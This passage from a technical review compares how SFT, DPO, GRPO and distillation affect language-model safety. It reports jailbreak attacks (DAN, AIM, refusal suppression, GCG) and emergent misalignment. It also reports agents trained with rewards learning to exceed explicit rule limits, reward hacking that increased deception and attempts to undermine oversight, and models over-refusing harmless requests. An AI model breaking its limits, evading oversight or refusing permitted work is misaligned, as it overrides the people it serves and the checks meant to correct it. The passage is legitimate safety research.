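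When rewards and safety are related, Cho and colleagues bound the change in the chance of a safe answer by the square root of another distance, the chi-squared divergence. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a very weak KL penalty, their bound becomes √(1/p − 1), where p is the starting model's chance of earning the reward. At p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is the largest change possible, so it rules nothing out. At p = 0.9 it is 0.33. The bound is therefore informative only for tasks the model already does well.

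A bigger gap is that the theory finds the best policy for each prompt separately. It therefore predicts no change in behavior on a harmful prompt that earns no reward whether the model refuses or complies. An equally idealized version of SFT would not change behavior on such prompts either. Benign fine-tuning damages safe behavior because all prompts share the same weights, which the theory does not include.

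### Benign reinforcement learning that weakened safety

On-policy training has weakened safety in at least two recent experiments with ordinary rewards. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took models they had trained to refuse harmful requests and used GRPO to train them further on 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of requests. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness. Safety declined in every model. The prompts called for long answers, and the models began to give longer and more detailed answers to harmful requests as well.

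A reward for helpfulness can conflict with refusing more easily than a reward for correct mathematics answers can, but rewards checked by a program can also conflict with safety. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent on tasks with explicit limits, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. The agent could always finish the task within the limit, but extra calls let it do more useful work and earn more reward.

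GRPO made the agent more productive but also taught it to break the limits. In one experiment, productivity conflicted with the limits in only a quarter of the training tasks, yet after 128 updates the agent profitably exceeded the limit in 97.9 percent of attempts on one type of task. It also began to break rules on some tasks where the starting model had never done so in testing. The reward measured real work accurately but did not count violations, so a scoring error did not cause this behavior.

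On 32 new tasks whose rules changed along the way, an agent trained with a fixed penalty subtracted for any violation completed 89.1 percent safely, compared with 53.1 percent for an agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents did all the required work, and both learned on-policy with GRPO, so the difference came from the reward.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

A company that releases a model often cannot control how its customers fine-tune it. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore changed the earlier stage, in which the model learns to refuse. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), is a version of GRPO that looks for a policy whose reward stays high after later changes:

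$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Q stands for any policy that later fine-tuning might produce, and ρ limits how far it can move on average. The worst Q shifts probability toward the answers with the lowest reward. Solving for it replaces the average reward in GRPO's objective with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

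Here λ sets how heavily low rewards count, and a very large λ gives ordinary GRPO. Suppose a steady policy gets a safety reward of 0.9 on every answer, while an uneven one gets 1 on 95 percent of its answers and 0 on the rest. GRPO scores the uneven policy higher because its average reward is 0.95. With λ at 0.2, FRPO scores the steady policy at 0.90 and the uneven one at 0.58. The rare unsafe answers matter because later training could make them common.

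Developers can estimate a suitable λ by dividing the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ). To choose ρ, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a model in 48 different ways. Most of the resulting models had a per-token KL divergence from the original between 0.02 and 0.3, and beyond 0.3 the model stopped being helpful. With a reward standard deviation of 0.07, this range gives values of λ from 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked well in practice.

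Mistral and Qwen models were trained with either GRPO or FRPO on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two methods produced similar safety scores and changed the models by about the same amount. The models were then fine-tuned with SFT on either Alpaca or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterward, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models, especially Mistral after training on GSM8K. A safety test before release would have missed this difference. The FRPO models learned the new task just as well. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the FRPO-trained Mistral model's score from 48.7 to 56.2 percent and the GRPO-trained model's score from 48.4 to 55.5 percent.

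The same approach also protected a skill unrelated to safety. A model that had learned mathematics through GRPO scored 73.0 percent on a mathematics test, but only 42.3 percent after SFT on programming. With FRPO and λ = 2, the score fell only to 64.5 percent, and the programming results were almost identical to those with GRPO. The best λ was larger here because the rewards varied about ten times as much. However, accuracy after SFT did not rise steadily with λ. It was 59.3 percent at λ = 0.2, 53.6 percent at λ = 0.5 and 64.5 percent at λ = 2.

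Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work after small changes. Adding it to GRPO preserved more safety than GRPO alone, but less than FRPO. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on a model's answers or none at all, so a limit on how much the answers change may describe later fine-tuning better than a limit on how much the weights change.

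FRPO's objective considers only policies within the KL budget, so it may not protect against somebody who deliberately trains a model on harmful data and is willing to exceed that budget and lose some helpfulness. In the UltraFeedback experiment, lower values of λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful, so FRPO offered a different trade-off from GRPO rather than improving both. Cooperative customers can add protection by including safety examples in their fine-tuning data. When the researchers mixed the model's own new answers to 5 percent of the safety prompts into the GSM8K data, the FRPO model kept more of its safety than the GRPO models did with the same addition.

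## Safety training on a model's own outputs or on others'

To teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, developers can train it on its own answers or on answers from people and other models. With DPO, models that learned from their own answers resisted hostile prompts much better than models that learned to prefer a stronger model's answers. How recent the model's own answers should be seems to depend on the training algorithm.

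### Where the answers enter the update

All three common algorithms change the weights to make some answers more likely. Write π for the model in training and ∇ for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. For a prompt x, and leaving out GRPO's clipping and KL penalty, the updates point in these directions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SFT:}\quad&\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\\
\text{DPO:}\quad&\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]\\
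\text{GRPO:}\quad&\tfrac1G\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),\qquad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

With SFT and DPO, the developer has to choose where the training answers come from. SFT makes an example answer more likely, whoever wrote it. DPO makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely, and the two can come from different sources. Standard GRPO uses only answers from the model itself and weights each one by its advantage.

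In DPO, the factor w determines how much a pair still affects the model:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π_ref is the frozen reference model and β is the weight on staying close to it. The margin m measures how far training has separated the two answers. It starts at 0, where w is 0.5. When m reaches 5, w is 0.007 and the pair hardly changes the model.

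With β at 0.1 and answers of 100 tokens, the model can reach that point by making each token of the better answer only 28 percent more likely and each token of the worse one 22 percent less likely. If the better answers all share a writing style, the model can do this by learning the style. The pairs then have almost no further effect, even if the model hasn't learned what makes an answer safe.

### One model's answers or several models'

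Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of DPO data on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first went through SFT on general and safety examples, then DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, with only the source of the answers changing. The researchers tested each model on 100 harmful prompts from the standard AdvBench set and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the worst score on a five-point scale.

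| Better answer in each pair | Worse answer | Average attack success | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's own, chosen by a reward model | model's own | 14% | 1–29% |
| from 11 models, chosen by a reward model | from the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| from an existing dataset, chosen by people | from the same dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| from 6 models, chosen by a reward model | from the same 6 | 28% | 3–45% |
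| GPT-4o's | model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| a larger model's | model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| from an existing dataset, chosen by people | model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. In a repeat of the comparison with general prompts, the source of the answers changed average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by at most about two points, so a developer who relied on such tests would not notice that the source matters for safety.

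The biggest differences in the table have more than one possible cause. In the last three rows, the outside answer always counts as the better one, even when the model's own answer was a good refusal, and DPO then makes that refusal less likely. The comparison between the first two rows is fairer because a reward model chose the answers in both cases. The gap there is 8 points, and for one Mistral model it is the difference between 1 successful attack and 4.

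The third row also shows that training on other models' answers need not do much harm. Both answers in those pairs came from other models, yet attacks succeeded about half as often as with GPT-4o's answers. Most of the harm seems to come from pairing another model's answer with one from the model being trained.

Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, training on answers from the pool of 11 models worked at least as well as training on the model's own answers in all six cases. GPT-4o's judgment is more relevant to safety, since a model can decline to help without using a stock phrase. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models also refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind.

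### Surface features as a shortcut

*More is Less* attributes this to DPO learning to recognize who wrote an answer. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. When both answers came from the model, the classifier's scores for the better and worse ones overlapped. DPO's loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps, as the formula for w predicts if the model has found an easy way to separate the answers. The loss fell slowly on the model's own pairs.

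Across the six models, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well, so making them harder to tell apart did not always help. Two answers that are nearly alike contain little information about which is safer.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the feature responsible, using pairs that set a dataset's preferred answer against the model's own. Attack success started at 51 percent. It was 49 percent after they matched the answers' average length, 60 percent after they removed formatting artifacts, and 53 percent after they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. None of these features explains the problem, so the shortcut is still a plausible hypothesis, but its cue has not been identified.

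Ease of separation cannot be the whole explanation either, because a clear refusal and instructions for a crime are also easy to tell apart, and the model should learn that difference. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on a public safety dataset. When they used all 63,094 pairs, a prompt that forbids the usual refusal phrases still succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. When they used only the 5,406 pairs that contained one safe and one unsafe answer, the prompt never succeeded, and the model refused about as many harmless requests as before. A clear contrast may therefore help if the two answers differ in safety.

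The choice of pairs can also distort comparisons between algorithms. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) started from an uncensored Llama model and found that GRPO made it safer than DPO did, with up to 6.6 percent fewer false refusals. The DPO pairs set answers from a safety-trained Llama against answers from the uncensored one, the kind of pairing that did worst in *More is Less*. The GRPO model learned from its own answers, and it also drafted, criticized and revised each one. The result therefore doesn't show how the two algorithms compare when both train on a model's own answers.

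### Fresh answers and slightly old ones

A model changes during training, so answers it generated earlier can be slightly out of date. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, tested whether this matters. They trained two models at once, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look acceptable and harmless requests to look dangerous. The defender learns to help with the harmless requests and steer away from the harmful ones, and a third model judges the defender's answers.

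The defender trained on answers from either its current version or a slow copy, whose weights are a running average of the defender's recent weights. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of hostile prompts. The DAN prompts ask the model to play a character who can "do anything now".

| Algorithm | Source of answers | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
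| none (starting model) | – | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| DPO | current model | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| DPO | slow copy | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| GRPO | current model | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| GRPO | slow copy | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

The slow copy greatly improved DPO and ruined GRPO, which ended up less safe than the starting model on two of the three sets.

The two losses use their data differently. DPO adjusts the model until, for any pair of answers,

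$$P(y_1\text{ is better than }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(y_1,y_2)}}$$

where m is the margin defined above, with y₁ and y₂ in place of the better and worse answers. This condition is the same whoever wrote the answers and whenever they did so, which means that an old pair can still teach DPO something correct.

GRPO estimates how a small change in the model would change its average reward, and the estimate is accurate only if the sampled answers appear as often as the current model would give them. Suppose the answers are sampled from the slow copy, which answers a prompt unsafely half the time, while the current model does so only 5 percent of the time. About half of each group will then be unsafe answers that the current model rarely gives, and its newer mistakes may not appear at all. Clipping makes this worse because a good answer sampled earlier is more likely to have passed the limit beyond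 which GRPO stops reinforcing it.

This explains why GRPO needs fresh answers and why DPO can work with old ones, but not why DPO should do better with old ones. Paulus and colleagues suggest that fresh answers make DPO overreact to its own latest changes and that the slow copy keeps training stable, but they did not test this separately. Their DPO method also releases the slow copy as the finished model, so some of the improvement could come from averaging the weights rather than from the training answers.

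None of this contradicts *More is Less*. The slow copy is an earlier version of the same model, so both answers in a pair still come from that model and are similar in style.

### Attack success beside over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a test on harmless prompts. WildJailbreak contains both harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless ones written to look like attacks. A simple combined score is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers minus the share of harmful prompts that succeed. This score is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that answers everything.

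| Model | Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 69.6% | 100.0% | 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO, slow copy | 8.5% | 94.4% | 85.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO, fresh | 22.3% | 93.6% | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 58.6% | 98.8% | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, slow copy | 6.4% | 69.9% | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO, fresh | 1.5% | 45.6% | 44.1 |

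GRPO defends Llama better against attacks, but the GRPO model refused more than half of the harmless prompts, and its combined score is barely above that of the untrained model. LifelongSA, an earlier defense that trains the attacker and defender in turn, is a more extreme case. Only 0.1 percent of harmful prompts succeeded against it, but it answered just 11.2 percent of harmless ones.

DPO has the higher combined score on both models, though the score treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which a developer may not want. Part of DPO's lead on Qwen comes from a better judging method rather than from its loss. The judge compared two answers side by side for DPO but scored each answer alone for GRPO. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers alone for DPO too, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent, which is worse than GRPO's 22.3. On HarmBench the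 two algorithms were then almost equal, at 14.1 and 14.9 percent.

These tests also used attacks prepared in advance. Against the DPO-trained Qwen model, 4.7 percent of the prepared HarmBench attacks succeeded, compared with 25.3 percent of attacks from GCG, a white-box method that uses the model's gradients to build a string of often meaningless text. The attacker in training produced only readable prompts, so the defender was not trained against such strings.

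### Supervised and reinforcement learning for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can make them worse at reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared training methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. SFT used three datasets of safe reasoning. Reinforcement learning used the prompts from one of them, STAR-1, but the model wrote its own answers and a reward model scored them. CPO, a preference method related to DPO, used the R2D-R1 dataset.

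AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. AIME 2024 is the mathematics competition.

| Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6% |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |

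Reinforcement learning did best, but the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. On AttaQ, switching from SFT to reinforcement learning with the same prompts raised the score by 0.02, while switching the SFT dataset from SafeChain to STAR-1 raised it by 0.39. CPO and SFT also scored nearly the same when trained on the same data. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning beat SFT by 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench when both used STAR-1, and CPO beat SFT by 0.04 and 0.12 when both used R2D-R1.

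SFT worked best when a closely related model wrote the training examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, and the distilled DeepSeek model gained 0.39 from training on them. Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different design and training history, gained only 0.02. Jia and colleagues found that the STAR-1 text was less predictable to Granite, which is consistent with the idea that models learn safety more easily from answers that resemble their own. Granite was also safer to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

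Reinforcement learning may preserve reasoning because it lets the model keep considering alternatives. The researchers measured the models' uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought can change direction. On harmful prompts, SFT reduced this uncertainty from 0.24 bits to 0.12, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.09. On mathematics problems, SFT reduced it from 3.12 bits to 2.73, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 3.00.

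The safety results have a serious gap because AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, and the study includes neither harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse nor attacks designed to get around its training. Some of reinforcement learning's lead could therefore come from the trained models refusing more often in general.

Rewards for safety can easily encourage a model to refuse harmless requests. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) added GRPO after SFT, with a reward of 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation tool gave the answer. The models became safer in all three families tested. On Qwen3-8B with ordinary SFT, for example, average harmfulness fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, though the GRPO models also had more training, so this is not a matched comparison. Under such a reward, a refusal can earn 1 on any prompt, while a helpful answer to a harmless question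 may earn only 0.95. *InvThink* therefore also tested a version that subtracts 0.3 for refusing a harmless request, which lowers the refusal's reward to 0.7, below that of the helpful answer.

### How long DPO's protection lasts

Benign fine-tuning can also weaken the protection that DPO gives. Guan and colleagues compared DPO with three steering methods, which change a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. They used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers for every method, then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples from Alpaca.

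The table shows average results over three models, before and after this fine-tuning. The AIM attack is a prompt to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression is an instruction not to use the usual refusal phrases. Flow was the strongest steering method, and results with the other two were almost the same as with no protection.

| Protection | AIM success | Refusal suppression success | Average rise | Harmless requests refused |
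|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.411 → 0.735 | 0.288 → 0.394 | 0.215 | 0.205 → 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.027 → 0.436 | 0.017 → 0.149 | 0.271 | 0.277 → 0.175 |
| Flow steering | 0.308 → 0.602 | 0.198 → 0.358 | 0.227 | 0.281 → 0.308 |

DPO models had the lowest attack success both before and after fine-tuning, but also the largest average rise, 0.271. This rise overstates DPO's fragility, because attack success rose by 0.215 even in models with no added protection, so only about 0.06 of the rise is particular to DPO. The DPO models also started near zero, so they had the most room to rise. After fine-tuning, attacks on them succeeded about half as often as attacks on the unprotected models.

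Results also varied widely between models around this average. Under the AIM attack, DPO's rate rose from 0.067 to 0.869 on Qwen 2.5 14B, but only from 0 to 0.029 on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the over-refusal came from the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which refused 69 percent of harmless requests after DPO and 48 percent without it. The study did not include SFT or reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether DPO's protection fades faster than theirs. Its attacks were fixed in advance, and some results come from a single training run.

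The wording of refusals may affect how long the refusal behavior lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are fragile because they are unlike the model's other outputs. The same short sentence follows thousands of unrelated requests, so the model learns it much as it would learn an arbitrary string. To check this, they measured how strongly one batch of examples pushed on the model's output layer. The push was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, and 7.3 for answers that explained why the particular request was harmful.

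They then ran SFT on each kind of answer and continued training on harmless data. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that got a harmful answer before and after the continued training.

| Safety prompts and model | Stock refusals | Explanatory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| SorryBench, Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |

Both models ended up safer with the explanatory answers than with stock refusals. But the harmful share rose by about as much during the continued training. For Qwen, it rose 30 points with explanatory answers and 26 with stock refusals, and for Mistral, 60 and 63. Most of the final advantage therefore existed before the continued training began.

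In Zhang and colleagues' DPO version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and separate scoring models pick one that is both safe and helpful. The selection matters because a model's own answers can also be stock refusals. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information on" or a close variant, and training on an unfiltered sample of them would reinforce this pattern.

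## The effect of rewards, teachers and training data

On-policy training tends to keep a model close to where it started, which helps preserve safe behavior when the new task is unrelated to safety. But several recent experiments suggest that the content of training may matter more than the algorithm. A model that trains on its own text can still pick up bad behavior from a misaligned teacher, and changing the training data often affects safety more than changing the algorithm.

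### Three ways to learn from a misaligned teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made their teachers by fine-tuning safe models on about 4,100 harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice or misleading critiques of financial plans. There were twelve kinds in all, from three subjects and four tasks. Each student began as a fresh copy of the same safe model and learned from a teacher on 240 harmless prompts, with up to five answers to each. The researchers compared three channels:

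- In SFT, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote.
- In off-policy distillation, the teacher also writes the answers, but the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

With π for the student, π_T for the teacher and x for an answer made of tokens x_i, the student minimizes

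$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SFT:}\quad&-\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_T}\textstyle\sum_i\log\pi(x_i\mid x_{<i})\\
\text{off-policy distillation:}\quad&\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_T}\textstyle\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)\\
\text{on-policy distillation:}\quad&\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\textstyle\sum_i\big[\log\pi(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\log\pi_T(x_i\mid x_{<i})\big]
\end{aligned}$$

For the first two channels, a judge model removed every teacher answer that looked even mildly harmful or incoherent. The same judge then scored the students' answers to new prompts from all twelve categories. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers.

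| Model | Teacher | SFT | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on about as much misalignment as off-policy distillation and 10 to 12 points more than SFT, even though the student trained only on text it had generated itself. All three methods used the same prompts, batch size and number of training steps, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each, so unequal training is unlikely to explain the results.

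Askin and colleagues had the judge screen the students' answers before each update, to test whether the teacher was reinforcing occasional harmful ones. The screening discarded 15 to 20 percent of the answers, but the students became just as misaligned. For Llama, the misalignment rate was 39.6 percent with the filter and 39.3 percent without it.

Filtering whole answers can miss the signal because it lies in the probabilities of ordinary words. Suppose that at one point in an answer about savings, the student gives "consider" a probability of 60 percent and "buy" 10 percent, while a reckless teacher gives each word 30 percent. On-policy distillation in effect rewards each word by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is −0.69 for "consider" and 1.10 for "buy". Neither word is harmful, and the full answer may be sensible, but the update makes the student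 a little more like the teacher, and a 200-word answer contributes many such updates.

The filter may also explain why SFT passed on less. Without a filter, SFT and off-policy distillation have the same optimum, because training on enough of the teacher's samples reproduces its probabilities. With a filter, SFT trains only on the teacher's acceptable answers, while distillation still uses the teacher's unfiltered probabilities at every token of those answers.

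These results don't contradict the finding that on-policy training stays near the starting model. That finding depends on many policies earning the full reward, but the distillation loss reaches its minimum only when the student matches the teacher.

### The same teacher with different data

Researchers can't tell from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's answers whether the teacher or the text matters more, because the same model writes the text and provides the training targets. They can test this with distillation, where one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities that the student learns to match.

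Askin and colleagues first varied which model wrote the text. In one test, the safe starting model wrote all the answers in advance, and the misaligned teacher supplied its probabilities for them. The students became about as misaligned as they did with the teacher's own text. In another test, a misaligned Qwen teacher supplied probabilities for text written by Qwen, OLMo or Llama models, and the students' average misalignment rates were 62.4, 59.9 and 58.9 percent, respectively.

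They then had a Qwen teacher trained on bad medical tutoring score text from a model trained on bad sports summaries. The student gave misaligned answers 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent when the tutoring teacher scored its own text. With the roles reversed, the rate was 12.8 percent. The student's pattern of failures across categories also resembled that of the teacher that supplied the probabilities.

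Changing the prompts had a much larger effect than changing the writer. The next table gives averages for Llama students of four misaligned teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3 percent of the time, and Llama did so 6.7 percent of the time before this training.

| Channel | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
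| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Students trained on the mathematics set picked up far less misbehavior, even though it had six times as many answers and twice as many training steps. This is probably because a mathematics solution has few places where a reckless model and a careful one would choose different words. These students still misbehaved more than the original model. In a smaller run, the training text was the correct reference solutions and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities. The rate of misbehavior still reached 21.8 percent, although a developer inspecting every line of the text would have found only correct mathematics.

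A safe teacher can also remove misalignment. Askin and colleagues took Llama and Qwen students that had been misaligned by SFT on harmful answers, and distilled the original safe model into them using 800 of those answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3 to 3.3 percent for the Llama students and from 70.1 to 0.4 percent for the Qwen students. The choice of algorithm clearly mattered here, but mainly because it determined which model the student learned from. In SFT that was the model that wrote the text, and in distillation it was the model that supplied the probabilities.

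These students and their teachers all had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each student shared a starting model with its teacher. Distillation from an unrelated model could pass on either more or less. The same judge filtered the training text and scored the results, so anything it fails to detect would affect both.

### Harmful rewards

A harmful reward can have the same effect as a harmful teacher. In *TokenBuncher*, a paper about defending models against malicious fine-tuning, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a harmful reward made models more harmful than SFT on harmful answers did with the same amount of compute, partly because it preserved more of their general ability.

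The tendency to preserve old skills helps a company that fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions and wants it to keep its other abilities. The downside is that it also helps someone who wants to use a capable model to commit a crime.

Whether on-policy training is safer therefore depends on the reward and the teacher. On-policy training can reasonably be expected to do less accidental damage when the reward is unrelated to safety. It gives no protection when the reward or the teacher favors harmful behavior, and both of these comparisons found it worse than SFT in that case. A reward may also favor harm unintentionally, as when an agent earns more reward for extra tool calls and is not penalized for breaking the rules against them.

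### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

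For each area, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and wrote matching sets of correct and incorrect answers. SFT on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while SFT on the correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

They also ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, using a grader that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment grew as training went on. The model wrote its own answers instead of learning from examples of bad ones, and it received a single score for each answer, which provides much less information than a full example. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require imitation, and on-policy sampling doesn't prevent it.

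The two methods differed when Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on "helpful-only" versions of the models, which had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. These versions were about as misaligned as the ordinary ones after SFT, but substantially more misaligned after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training, which makes sense because such training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives sometimes. Prior safety training may therefore offer some protection against a bad reward, though less and less as training continues.

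These experiments don't show which method causes more emergent misalignment. The SFT experiments used GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning experiments used o3-mini, so the model differed as well as the algorithm. For each reinforcement learning run, the researchers also chose the latest checkpoint that was still mostly coherent, and later checkpoints might have been more misaligned.

In another test, they trained models to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. This did not produce broad misalignment, but it increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Standard questions about ruling the world or making quick money could miss that kind of harm.

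### Stopping before the damage

The length of training can matter as much as the algorithm. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used SFT to fine-tune GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and had a judge score the completions. They counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

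Only two of the 12 open models were misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were misaligned in one run. For these five models, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint, out of 40 training steps, at which the misalignment was not yet significant:

| Model and run | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
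| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, stopping training at that point removed the measured misalignment and kept 93 percent of task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't offer checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3 percent of its default instead. That removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance.

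"Safe" here means that the test found no significant difference, and a larger test might find one. Schreiber and Goldstein also used the same test to choose each checkpoint and to declare it safe. On adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. For Qwen3-235B, stopping early seems to have kept the problem from showing up on ordinary prompts without removing it.

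Whether early stopping worked depended on the training content. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6 percent of the task. No checkpoint both kept 90 percent of task performance and stayed safe. Bad medical advice is close to the harm that the test measures, so there may be little gap between learning the task and failing the test.

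Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a similar link with risky financial advice. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B, but none let the model learn the advice equally well with meaningfully less broad misalignment. This result fits the medical one better than the coding one. It also relies on a different measure, training loss, which can keep falling after a model has stopped improving at the task.

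*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared changes to the training method with changes to the data. A KL penalty toward the original model largely prevented emergent misalignment, but because the penalty restrains every kind of change, the model also struggled to learn a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behavior.

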